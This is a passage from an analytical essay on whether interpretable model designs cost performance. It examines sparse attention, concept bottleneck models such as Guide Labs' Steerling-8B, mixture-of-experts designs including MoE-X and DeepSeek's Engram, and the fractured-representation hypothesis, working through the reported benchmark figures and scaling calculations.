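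The researchers measured how legible the features are, which many people making similar claims don't do. For each feature, they took all the images that activate it and used the original CLIP to calculate how similar those images were to one another. On one dataset the average similarity was 0.559 for Sparse+, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two sparse autoencoders trained on existing CLIP models, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. At least one of those autoencoders was for a smaller CLIP, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers also connected Sparse+ to a language model. Switching off the features for "dog" and boosting those for "cat" changed the model's description of a picture accordingly, which shows that the model uses the features. But the features form only the last layer, and everything that computes them is as opaque as before.

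Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a larger gain in one family of models. Their system feeds images to a language model through a small trainable layer that translates the output of an image encoder. They added a penalty to its training that grows when a sparse autoencoder, trained earlier on text, can't reconstruct the translated image. This pushes the layer to describe pictures in combinations of concepts that researchers have already labelled. Accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, changed as follows for three image encoders:

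| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.0 → 41.0 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 40.5 → 39.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 44.9 → 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3 → 44.5 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

Adding the penalty raised accuracy by as much as 10.6 points with LLaMA and lowered it in every case with Gemma. On other tests, LLaMA's scores mostly rose and Gemma's were mixed. The LLaMA gains are a fairly clean case of a legibility constraint improving learning, because the finished system has the same size and structure with or without the penalty. But LLaMA's scores without the penalty were oddly low, below those of a Gemma model a quarter of its size with every encoder.

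Kravets and colleagues found a likely reason. Without the penalty, images gradually came to resemble text concepts in the later layers of the Gemma models, but they never did in LLaMA. The penalty may have fixed a specific fault in how LLaMA received images, in which case another remedy might have worked as well. The accounting also leaves out the compute used to train the text autoencoders. The extra training needed little compute only because someone had already trained them, and training the set for Gemma took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3.

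Legibility clearly improved. Another language model judged how often the most active concepts matched something in the picture, and the match rate more than tripled on average. Removing a concept from one part of a picture could also make the model stop describing the object there, at least with the DINOv2 encoder, which preserves information about where things are.

### Sparse attention

Commercial developers have adopted sparsity most readily in attention. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the attention computation. With 64,000 tokens of context, attention takes an estimated 70% to 80% of the time needed to generate each token.

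*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the model attends to compressed summaries of blocks of earlier tokens, the full content of the few blocks that seem most relevant, and the most recent tokens. A learned gate weighs the three results. In a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, the design matched or beat full attention on average and ran substantially faster on long texts. DeepSeek-V3.2, released later that year, uses a simpler method, which *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes. A small indexer uses little compute to score every earlier token, and full attention then covers only the k tokens with the highest scores. If k were 2,000 and the text had 64,000 tokens, the main calculation would shrink about 32-fold.

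So sparsity has a compute ratio below 1 here, at least for long texts. It's less clear that sparsity improved the quality of the answers, because Yuan and colleagues also added summaries and gates that full attention lacks. They didn't measure legibility, since their goal was speed. Someone studying such a model can see which tokens it ignored, but thousands of other tokens may remain, and the indexer is another network to explain.

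Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, used sparse attention to make models legible. They start with a trained model and give each connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. Further training then solves

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is slightly above the original model's loss. An automatic weight on the loss adjusts the pressure. If the model predicts well enough, training closes more gates, and if the loss rises too far, training gives priority to prediction. This is a dial that sets itself.

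Only 0.22% of attention connections stayed open in GPT-2, and 0.44% in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. The circuits behind particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the few remaining heads showed the familiar pattern of looking back a fixed distance and copying what they found. Circuit size is again a proxy, and the method for finding circuits also relies on freezing the other components, so these circuits need the same faithfulness checks as OpenAI's.

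Draye and colleagues describe the method as making attention sparse without sacrificing performance, which is nearly right. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. If 1.7 of OLMo's loss is irreducible (an assumed figure), the rest rises by about 7%. That would be equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about four if the scaling exponent α is 0.05, or about two if it is 0.1. This may be acceptable for a model people want to study, and a stricter target could reduce the loss increase but slow training. But the method is only designed to keep the loss close to its original value, so it can't show that legibility improves performance.

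### Why hardware favours the less legible kind

DeepSeek saves compute by skipping most tokens, while OpenAI's sparse models need much more compute even though most of their weights are zero. Much of the difference comes from where the zeros are. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply solid rectangular blocks of numbers. On the H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chips also read neighbouring numbers from memory much faster than scattered ones.

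Earlier methods that selected tokens one by one needed less arithmetic in theory but used the hardware so inefficiently that training was slow. Yuan and colleagues therefore make their model select whole blocks of neighbouring tokens. This loses little because relevant tokens tend to sit close together.

The zeros in a weight-sparse transformer follow no such pattern, because training keeps whichever connections the task needs, wherever they fall. A chip that processes the weights in blocks spends nearly all its computation on zeros. It can handle the nonzero weights individually on its slower units, but Gao and colleagues found this worthwhile only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training is also inefficient because it has to calculate updates for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which to keep.

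Chip makers do support one regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It can at most double the speed, and OpenAI's team usually gained less than that. It also keeps half the weights, far more than the one in a thousand that made the circuits readable. Special chips would help only up to a point, because they would need extra space for wiring that can carry any weight to any part of the calculation.

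Developers who want cheaper models will therefore tend to choose sparsity in large, regular blocks. Mixture-of-experts models already do this by using only some large groups of weights, called experts, for each token. Gao and colleagues hope to combine this with sparse weights inside each expert. Choosing whole experts would suit the hardware and might help separate concepts, but those sparse weights would still be inefficient to process.

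## Can models built around named concepts keep up?

Even when a sparse network develops recognisable parts, researchers still have to work out what each part means. Designers can avoid that step by choosing the concepts before training and making the model calculate a score for each one. This could hurt performance, because the designers' list may leave out things the task requires. But Guide Labs, a company that builds and sells legible language models, reports only a small loss in performance for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that it described in August 2026.

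### From concept scores to a prediction

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first turns an input x into a list of concept scores c, and the second predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

For a photograph of a bird, the scores might be 0.95 for "has wings", 0.80 for "hooked beak" and 0.10 for "webbed feet". If the second stage is a weighted sum, users can see how much each score added to the prediction. Training needs examples in which someone has marked both the concepts and the right answer, because it minimises

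prediction loss + λ · concept loss

where the prediction loss measures the error in the final answer, the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the marked concepts, and λ sets the balance.

Users can also correct a concept's score. Suppose the model mistakes a gull for a hawk because the bird's feet are in shadow. A birdwatcher who can make out the feet changes "webbed feet" from 0.10 to 1, and the second stage recalculates. If that concept has a weight of 3 for "gull", the gull's score rises by 2.7. An ordinary network usually has no single number for webbed feet that a user could change.

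Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays and bird photographs, where its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. Experts already had lists of relevant features for both tasks, but no such list exists for language. In their survey of legible language models, Gao and colleagues (a different group from the OpenAI team) note that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the concepts don't cover.

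Barbiero and colleagues express this limit as

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. Y is the right answer, Ŷ the prediction, C the concept scores and Z the model's full representation of the input. The scores are computed from Z, so they can't contain more information about the answer than Z does, and a simple second stage may not use all of that information. The best possible concept model therefore can't beat the best possible opaque one. A concept model might still learn more from a limited number of examples, as in the constraint route, because the inequality doesn't cover how easily a model learns.

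### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can also contain information that has nothing to do with its name. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a model has to tell sparrows from albatrosses, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept should be useless and the model should be right half the time. But joint training can teach the first stage to give albatrosses 0.99 and sparrows 0.90. The second stage can then calculate

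probability of albatross = σ(100 · (c − 0.945))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The result is 98.9% for a score of 0.99 and 1.1% for a score of 0.90, so the model identifies every bird correctly. These are the losses, using the standard formula in which a score of c for a concept that is present costs −ln c:

| | Both birds at 0.99 | Albatross 0.99, sparrow 0.90 |
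|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Average concept loss | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Average prediction loss | 0.693 | 0.011 |

The hidden code adds 0.048 to the concept loss and removes 0.682 from the prediction loss, so training will favour it unless λ is above about 14. Even then, a smaller gap between the two scores would add less to the concept loss, and a steeper second stage could still separate them.

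Someone who checks the concept will probably miss the problem, because "has wings" is right for every photograph if any score above 0.5 counts as a yes. But suppose a user sees a score of 0.90 for a sparrow and changes it to 1, since the bird certainly has wings. The model, which had identified the sparrow correctly, now gives a 99.6% probability that it is an albatross.

Leakage can therefore make it seem that legibility doesn't reduce accuracy, because a concept model may match an opaque one only by using its hidden code. In this example, rounding each score to 0 or 1 before measuring accuracy would expose the code, because accuracy would fall back to 50%. Rounding might not be enough in a model with thousands of concepts, which could encode the species in a pattern of wrong yes-or-no answers about irrelevant concepts.

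One remedy is to train the second stage on the marked concepts instead of the model's own scores, as Koh and colleagues did, so that it never learns to treat 0.90 and 0.99 differently. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, object that a large language model trained entirely this way would not have learned to handle the imperfect scores it produces in use.

Another remedy is a side channel, a separate path for information that the concepts miss. The model is then less likely to encode that information in a concept score, but part of each prediction no longer passes through the concepts. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that also uses adversarial training to remove concept-related information from the side channel, so that the channel can't simply replace the concepts. Other designs represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. This lets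 the model express finer distinctions, but presumably also allows more leakage.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor model design. Their Standard Interpretable Model is a theory for deriving legible designs from a description of what the user can understand. The model's concepts have to match the user's, its predictions have to depend only on those concepts, and it has to combine them in ways the user can follow. A model that meets these conditions is subject to the information limit, so they add a residual that supplies what the concepts miss:

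f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

F is the legible part and r is an unrestricted network.

Training the legible part, F, together with the residual, r, can leave F contributing little to the predictions. In one of Barbiero and colleagues' examples, F has to recognise apples from the concepts "round" and "size", while r can use texture. If texture is the easier clue, r soon makes the predictions by itself and F stops learning. Barbiero and colleagues instead train F on its own loss and let r learn only to correct F's predictions, without changing F. Switching r off then leaves exactly the legible model that training F alone would have produced.

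They also propose that changing a concept should have the same effect with or without the residual. If setting "round" to zero lowers the score for "apple" by 0.5 in the legible part, it should also lower the full model's score by 0.5. They report that language models designed with the theory match equivalent opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability".

The argument about residuals supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the legible part is right 70% of the time and the full model 90%. The extra 20 points come from a network that nobody can read, so the full model breaks the condition that predictions depend only on concepts. Users still get a valuable legible part that the residual hasn't distorted, but the trade-off between legibility and accuracy remains, and its size depends on how much the residual contributes. In principle, such a model could match an opaque model's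 accuracy even if its concepts contributed nothing.

### How Steerling-8B uses its concepts

Steerling-8B is the largest test of a concept layer so far. Guide Labs made its own list of concepts because no suitable one existed. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model wrote about 500 million tags for the passages. Software grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, such as topics, tones and types of reasoning. A second model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

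To check the names, Guide Labs showed people the characteristic words for 100 concepts without saying what the concepts were. The words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and seemed incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, people rated the software's names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. The names seem to suit the words, but Guide Labs didn't test whether the finished model uses each concept in the way its name implies.

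Automatic labels can also be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues showed pairs of pictures to two vision-language models and asked which picture was redder. The models made many mistakes, and their answers could change when the pictures swapped places. When the researchers compared one model's internal representations of the pictures with its representations of examples already sorted by redness, they recovered the right order every time. A label may therefore be wrong even when the labelling model contains the information needed to get it right.

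Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked tokens within blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. Just before the output layer, the model represents each position in the text as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The concept layer divides this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, u, does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model developed during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any possible token y is an exact sum:

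score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

where w_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. Users can break the first term down further and see how much, say, a football concept added to the score of the word "goal".

Since ε is the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original h in normal use, so the output layer receives everything it would in an ordinary transformer. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, and they carry useful information only because of the training. Guide Labs trained the named concepts to match the labels and the unnamed ones to represent what the labels left out. It also penalised overlap between the two groups and randomly dropped some of the residual ε, so that the model would rely on it less.

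To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's named concept scores with the labelled ones during the main training run. It did this every time at first, then gradually reduced the rate to half. In a smaller experiment, reducing the rate to zero had no visible effect on capability, but the concepts matched their names less well. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at half.

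### What the concept layer costs

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. One consisted of ordinary language models that predict the next token, another of diffusion models like Steerling, and the other two added the concept layer to each of these designs. They describe the cost as a small, fixed offset in the scaling fits, not a penalty that grows with compute. The fits have the form

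L = a · C^(−α)

where L is the lowest loss the family reached with compute C. This is the earlier formula without the irreducible loss E. The exponents were:

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token models | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion models | 0.053 | 0.072 |

The loss falls faster with compute in both concept families. For next-token models, the compute ratio r satisfies

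a_concept · (rC)^(−0.070) = a_opaque · C^(−0.060)

and therefore

r = (a_concept / a_opaque)^14.3 · C^(−0.143).

The ratio falls by 28% each time compute increases tenfold. For diffusion models, the same calculation gives a fall of 46%. A fixed difference between exponents therefore means that the percentage of extra compute changes with scale. If these trends continued, the concept models would eventually need less compute than the opaque ones.

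Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to a handicap in the smallest models. Every model had the same concept library, which took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As that share shrinks, the concept models seem to improve unusually fast. The falling ratio is therefore poor evidence that concepts help a large model learn.

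The ratio is also unknown, because Madsen and colleagues report the exponents but not the constants a_concept and a_opaque. A 1% difference between the constants would change the ratio by about 15%, so guessing them would be useless. Under the paper's formula, the concept layer adds roughly 3.5% to the computation for each token at Steerling's size, so the compute ratio would be about 1.035 if the layer had no effect on learning.

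The matched comparison also stops far below that size. Madsen and colleagues describe their results as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list span a 17-fold range for the opaque families and a 31-fold range for the concept families. Steerling used 760 times the largest opaque compute budget. Its final loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small concept models. Without a matching opaque model, nobody can say how much of Steerling's loss comes from the concepts.

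The comparison suggests that a concept layer with a residual slightly reduces performance. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was clearly worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four possible answers, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. It still had all its unnamed concepts, and would presumably have done worse with only the named ones.

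### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which it says took 2 to 16 times more compute to train. These are average scores, in per cent, on seven tests before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) and on a different set of six tests after it:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
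| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average is 6.2 points below the average of the other six models, which is the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10% of them. Its average is higher than LLaMA2's and DeepSeek's only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Without that test, Steerling averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Guide Labs had added mathematical text late in training to correct a weakness, which helped raise Steerling's GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

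After instruction tuning, the gap grows to 11.8 points, or about 26%. LLaDA leads Steerling by 21 points. It is the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model and Guide Labs partly followed its tuning recipe.

The models differ in data and training as well as compute, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of legibility on performance. Guide Labs traced some of Steerling's weaknesses to masking too much text during training and including too little mathematics and code. A developer choosing a small model would still see a substantial difference in performance, even though every competitor in the table was more than a year old when Steerling appeared.

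### How much passes outside the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues conclude that legibility improves with scale, using four measures that they chose. Steerling's results were:

| Measure | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: error in detecting the labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss: overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.86 |
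| Concept contribution: share of the output score from named and unnamed concepts together | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Concept alignment: how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved with compute in the smaller models. But training directly minimises the first two and encourages improvement in the third, so their improvement partly reflects larger models being better at meeting their training targets. Alignment is a more independent test because training doesn't directly target it, but the same language model that wrote the original tags also judged alignment. All four measures are proxies for legibility, since none tests whether a person can use the concepts to predict what Steerling will do.

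The concept loss is especially hard to interpret because nearly all 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. Steerling's loss of 0.002 may therefore be less impressive than it looks.

Concept contribution is the closest to an answer about how much of a prediction passes outside the named concepts. It compares the sizes of the three terms in the output score:

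(|k·w_y| + |u·w_y|) / (|k·w_y| + |u·w_y| + |ε·w_y|)

After instruction tuning, the residual accounts for the remaining 11% on average. But the 89% that comes from concepts includes the unnamed ones. Suppose the named concepts add 7.9 to a token's score, the unnamed ones add 1.0 and the residual adds 1.1. Concepts then contribute 89% of the score, and the named ones contribute 79%. If the named concepts add 1.0 and the unnamed ones add 7.9, concepts still contribute 89%, but the named ones contribute only 10%. So at least 11% of Steerling's output bypasses its named concepts, and the true share could be much higher. Someone would have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

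Barbiero and colleagues instead measured how far changes in Steerling's output depend on changes in the scores of its most active named concepts, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). With about 500 concepts, the result was below 0.1. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5, scored above 0.8 on a similar test. This is encouraging, although Barbiero gave Guide Labs feedback on its paper and so isn't a complete outsider. The test also left out the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the full output comes from the named ones. And it can't detect leakage, because an output that depends on extra information hidden in the scores still depends on the scores.

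A more practical test is whether people can use the concepts to control the model. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the model's internal activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. At the end of the main training run, the averages were 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them.

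Guide Labs attributed this to the model never having encountered such changes during training, and added a short training phase that taught it to respond to them. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06 with little effect on capability, but quality was still well below what the prompt had achieved. Although the output scores were an exact sum of concepts, this hadn't let anyone predict how the rest of the network would respond when a concept was changed.

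## Do modular designs perform better, and are their parts readable?

A concept layer like Steerling's makes only the last step of a language model readable. A modular network has parts with separate jobs and limited interaction, so people might hope to understand the whole network one part at a time.

Division could also improve performance. In an undivided network, a training example about tax law changes weights that also help with French poetry, and may make the poetry worse. Separate parts would reduce this interference. A part that has learned to add could be used for both recipes and invoices, so the network would need to learn addition only once. If a network can select the parts an input needs, it can skip the rest and save compute. None of these benefits depends on people understanding what the parts do, so a modular network could perform very well and still be unreadable.

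### How a mixture of experts saves compute

The most common modular design is the mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has a block of neurons that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x)

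where x is the token's activations, fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and ωⱼ is a weight based on the router's score. The weight is zero for every expert the router leaves out, so the model never has to run those experts.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek, compares a mixture of experts with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The mixture of experts had 26.7 billion parameters but used only 3.8 billion for each token, which went through two experts that always run and 6 of 72 others. The dense model had 4.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens with about the same compute. On a standard collection of text, the mixture of experts had a loss of 1.960, against 2.091 for the dense model. If loss falls with compute as it did for Guide Labs' ordinary next-token models, with an exponent of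 0.06, the dense model would need about three times as much compute to match that loss.

A saving of that size explains why Cheng and colleagues call the mixture of experts the "de facto standard" for frontier models. Leading open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use it to reach hundreds of billions of parameters. The main drawback is memory, because the hardware has to store every expert, even those a given token doesn't use.

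### Whether experts have jobs people can name

Developers mostly train routers to spread work evenly among "experts", which need not specialize in subjects like law or chemistry as the name suggests. If a router kept choosing the same few experts, the others would learn little and their hardware would sit idle. Gao and colleagues note in their survey of legible language models that ordinary routing typically aims for this balance rather than clear meaning.

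Spreading tokens evenly across experts makes it less likely that each expert has a job we can name. When 6 of 72 experts run on each token, each expert handles one token in twelve on average. If legal text makes up 1% of the training data, an expert that handled all the legal tokens and no others would have only about an eighth of its share, so it would have to process unrelated text too. If programming code made up 30% of the data, it would fill about 22 experts, and the label "code" would not distinguish between them.

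Individual neurons seem easier to read inside experts than in dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes to test how many neurons it takes to identify a concept in OLMo-family models. One neuron was often almost enough in a mixture of experts, while dense models did much worse with one and needed several to do well. This suggests that routing reduces superposition, as far as probes can show.

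A readable neuron doesn't mean that the whole expert has a single function, though. One expert could contain a neuron for dates, another for birds and another for semicolons. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that an expert mixes unrelated concepts while the path a token takes through the experts has a single meaning. Even if this is right, there are too many paths to list. In DeepSeek's model, a router can choose 6 of 72 experts in about 156 million ways, and there are 30 layers.

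Designers can also assign each expert's job in advance. Apollo-MoE, a design that Gao and colleagues describe, organises its experts by language family. Users then know which texts an expert handles, but not what it computes.

### Designs meant to make experts readable

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first studied what makes neurons readable by training small language models on written records of chess games. Chess lets researchers check whether a neuron is active exactly when, say, a knight stands on a particular square. Wider layers made the neurons match the board better, and sparser activations usually did too.

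A mixture of experts is already wide and sparse. If zⱼ is the list of activations inside expert j, and Wⱼ is the set of weights that turns them into the expert's output, then

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ Wⱼ zⱼ = [W₁ W₂ … W_M] · [ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …, ω_M z_M]

The right-hand side is a single very wide layer in which every neuron of every unused expert is zero. But most neurons inside the chosen experts are still active at once. Yang and colleagues therefore built MoE-X, which sets negative activations to zero. Its router also prefers experts that it expects to have few active neurons. It estimates their number as

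D · Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μⱼ and σⱼ are the estimated mean and spread of their values before negative ones become zero, and Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ) is the resulting probability that a value is positive. The router can calculate this without running the expert.

The chess test compared designs that use the same number of parameters for each token. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the board:

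| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Switch (ordinary mixture of experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

MoE-X was more legible than the dense model on both measures and performed no worse. Its loss was 0.002 lower, but that difference is too small to show that readable experts learn better, especially as Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model. Much of the improvement in legibility already appeared with an ordinary mixture of experts. Setting negative activations to zero then raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router on its own raised it only to 0.740. So most of the additional legibility came from sparsity inside the experts rather than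 from a better choice of experts.

Monet takes division much further, with hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, each meant to match one feature. To save memory, it assembles them from shared components, so 500 components of one kind and 500 of another would give 250,000 experts. In the chess test, both versions of Monet had a slightly lower loss than the dense model but were less legible. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shared components stop the experts from working independently. However, they scored individual neurons rather than whole experts, which are what Monet's designers wanted to match features, so the test may understate Monet's legibility.

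The results on English text are weaker evidence about performance, because MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and the small dense model used 124 million. MoE-X had a higher prediction error than ordinary mixtures of experts of the same size in five of eight comparisons, by 1% to 9%. A language model's descriptions of the smaller MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as its descriptions of the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. MoE-X also avoids the autoencoder's loss of information, because its neurons are part of the model itself. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most designs of this kind only at small or moderate scale.

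### Engram: a table for stored patterns

Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University presented in January 2026, separates stored patterns from other computation. Ordinary transformers use several layers to reassemble familiar phrases every time they occur. In the Engram paper, Cheng and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model treats "Wales" as a country in its first layers, identifies a royal title by the fourth, and identifies Diana only at the sixth.

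Engram looks such phrases up in a table. It takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization, and uses fixed formulas to turn each phrase into addresses in the table. Each address holds a list of numbers learned during training. Different phrases sometimes share an address, so Engram uses eight formulas for each phrase length to reduce the effect of these overlaps.

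The retrieved numbers don't depend on the rest of the text, but their relevance does. Engram therefore calculates a gate

α = σ(h·k/√d)

where h is the model's current activations, k is a list of numbers computed from the table entries, d is the length of both lists, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size. It then multiplies the retrieved information by α and adds it to its activations. If the entry doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the entry has little effect.

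To make room for the table, the researchers removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts and gave their 5.7 billion parameters to Engram. The total number of parameters, the number used per token and the training text stayed the same. These are some of the results, with test scores in per cent:

| Test | Dense | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text (lower is better) | 2.091 | 1.960 | 1.950 |
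| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Engram beat the mixture of experts on all 27 benchmark scores. It reached the same final loss after 46,000 of 50,000 training steps, using about 92% of the compute. In smaller experiments, the best split gave 75% to 80% of the spare parameters to the experts and the rest to Engram's lookup table. Giving the experts 40% worked about as well as giving them everything, but smaller shares did worse because a table can't replace computation that depends on context.

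The table of phrases, perhaps surprisingly, helped reasoning more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layers. When they converted each layer's activations into a prediction, the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final answer than the mixture of experts' early layers were to its own. The Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the mixture of experts. The table seems to spare the early layers from assembling phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. This fits the reasoning gains but doesn't prove that the extra depth caused them.

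The researchers also switched the table off in the trained model. The model kept only 29% of its normal score on TriviaQA, but 81% to 93% on reading tasks, where the answer is in the text. Training had never prepared the model to work without the table, so the disruption itself may have caused some of the drop. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of task suggests that people can correctly say what the table is mostly for.

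Anyone can calculate which addresses in the table a phrase uses, but the entries are harder to read because they are lists of unlabelled numbers. Some gates open at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". Each token has eight gates, though, and Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that best matched such patterns, noting that others had no clear meaning. DeepSeek designed Engram for performance, so its partial legibility is a by-product. Because the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can also fetch entries before the model needs them, and keeping a table of 100 billion parameters outside the graphics processor slowed generation by less than 3%.

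### Networks that fail to divide

Engineers imposed the divisions in these models. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training usually doesn't produce good divisions. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a trained network tends to split one concept into several disconnected copies (fractured) and to mix abilities that should be independent (entangled). A network might learn one way to add prices and another to add distances, and a change to either might disturb its grammar. Its answers could all be correct, but it would generalise poorly and struggle to learn more.

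The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. A small network generated each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position, and the site altered and combined the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next set. One of the resulting pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and its output was virtually identical.

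The only input is a position, so researchers can display everything a neuron does as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways. The trained network's disorder remained when the researchers examined combinations of neurons, which might have looked tidier than single ones.

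The comparison proves that two networks can give the same answers with very different internals. It doesn't show that gradient descent always causes the disorder, because the skulls also had different histories. Picbreeder's visitors had found symmetrical shapes and faces long before the skull. When AI models took the visitors' place in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), they also bred a skull. Its network was less fractured than the trained one but had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth.

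Gradient descent can also find more orderly solutions in the right architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what remained. One network that draws a skull shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and developed clearer, more symmetrical parts. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't produce this order. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture. Do and colleagues' score counts a weight as good if the picture stays recognisable after a small change to that weight, so a weight that does almost nothing could also count as good.

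### Whether better-organised networks learn better

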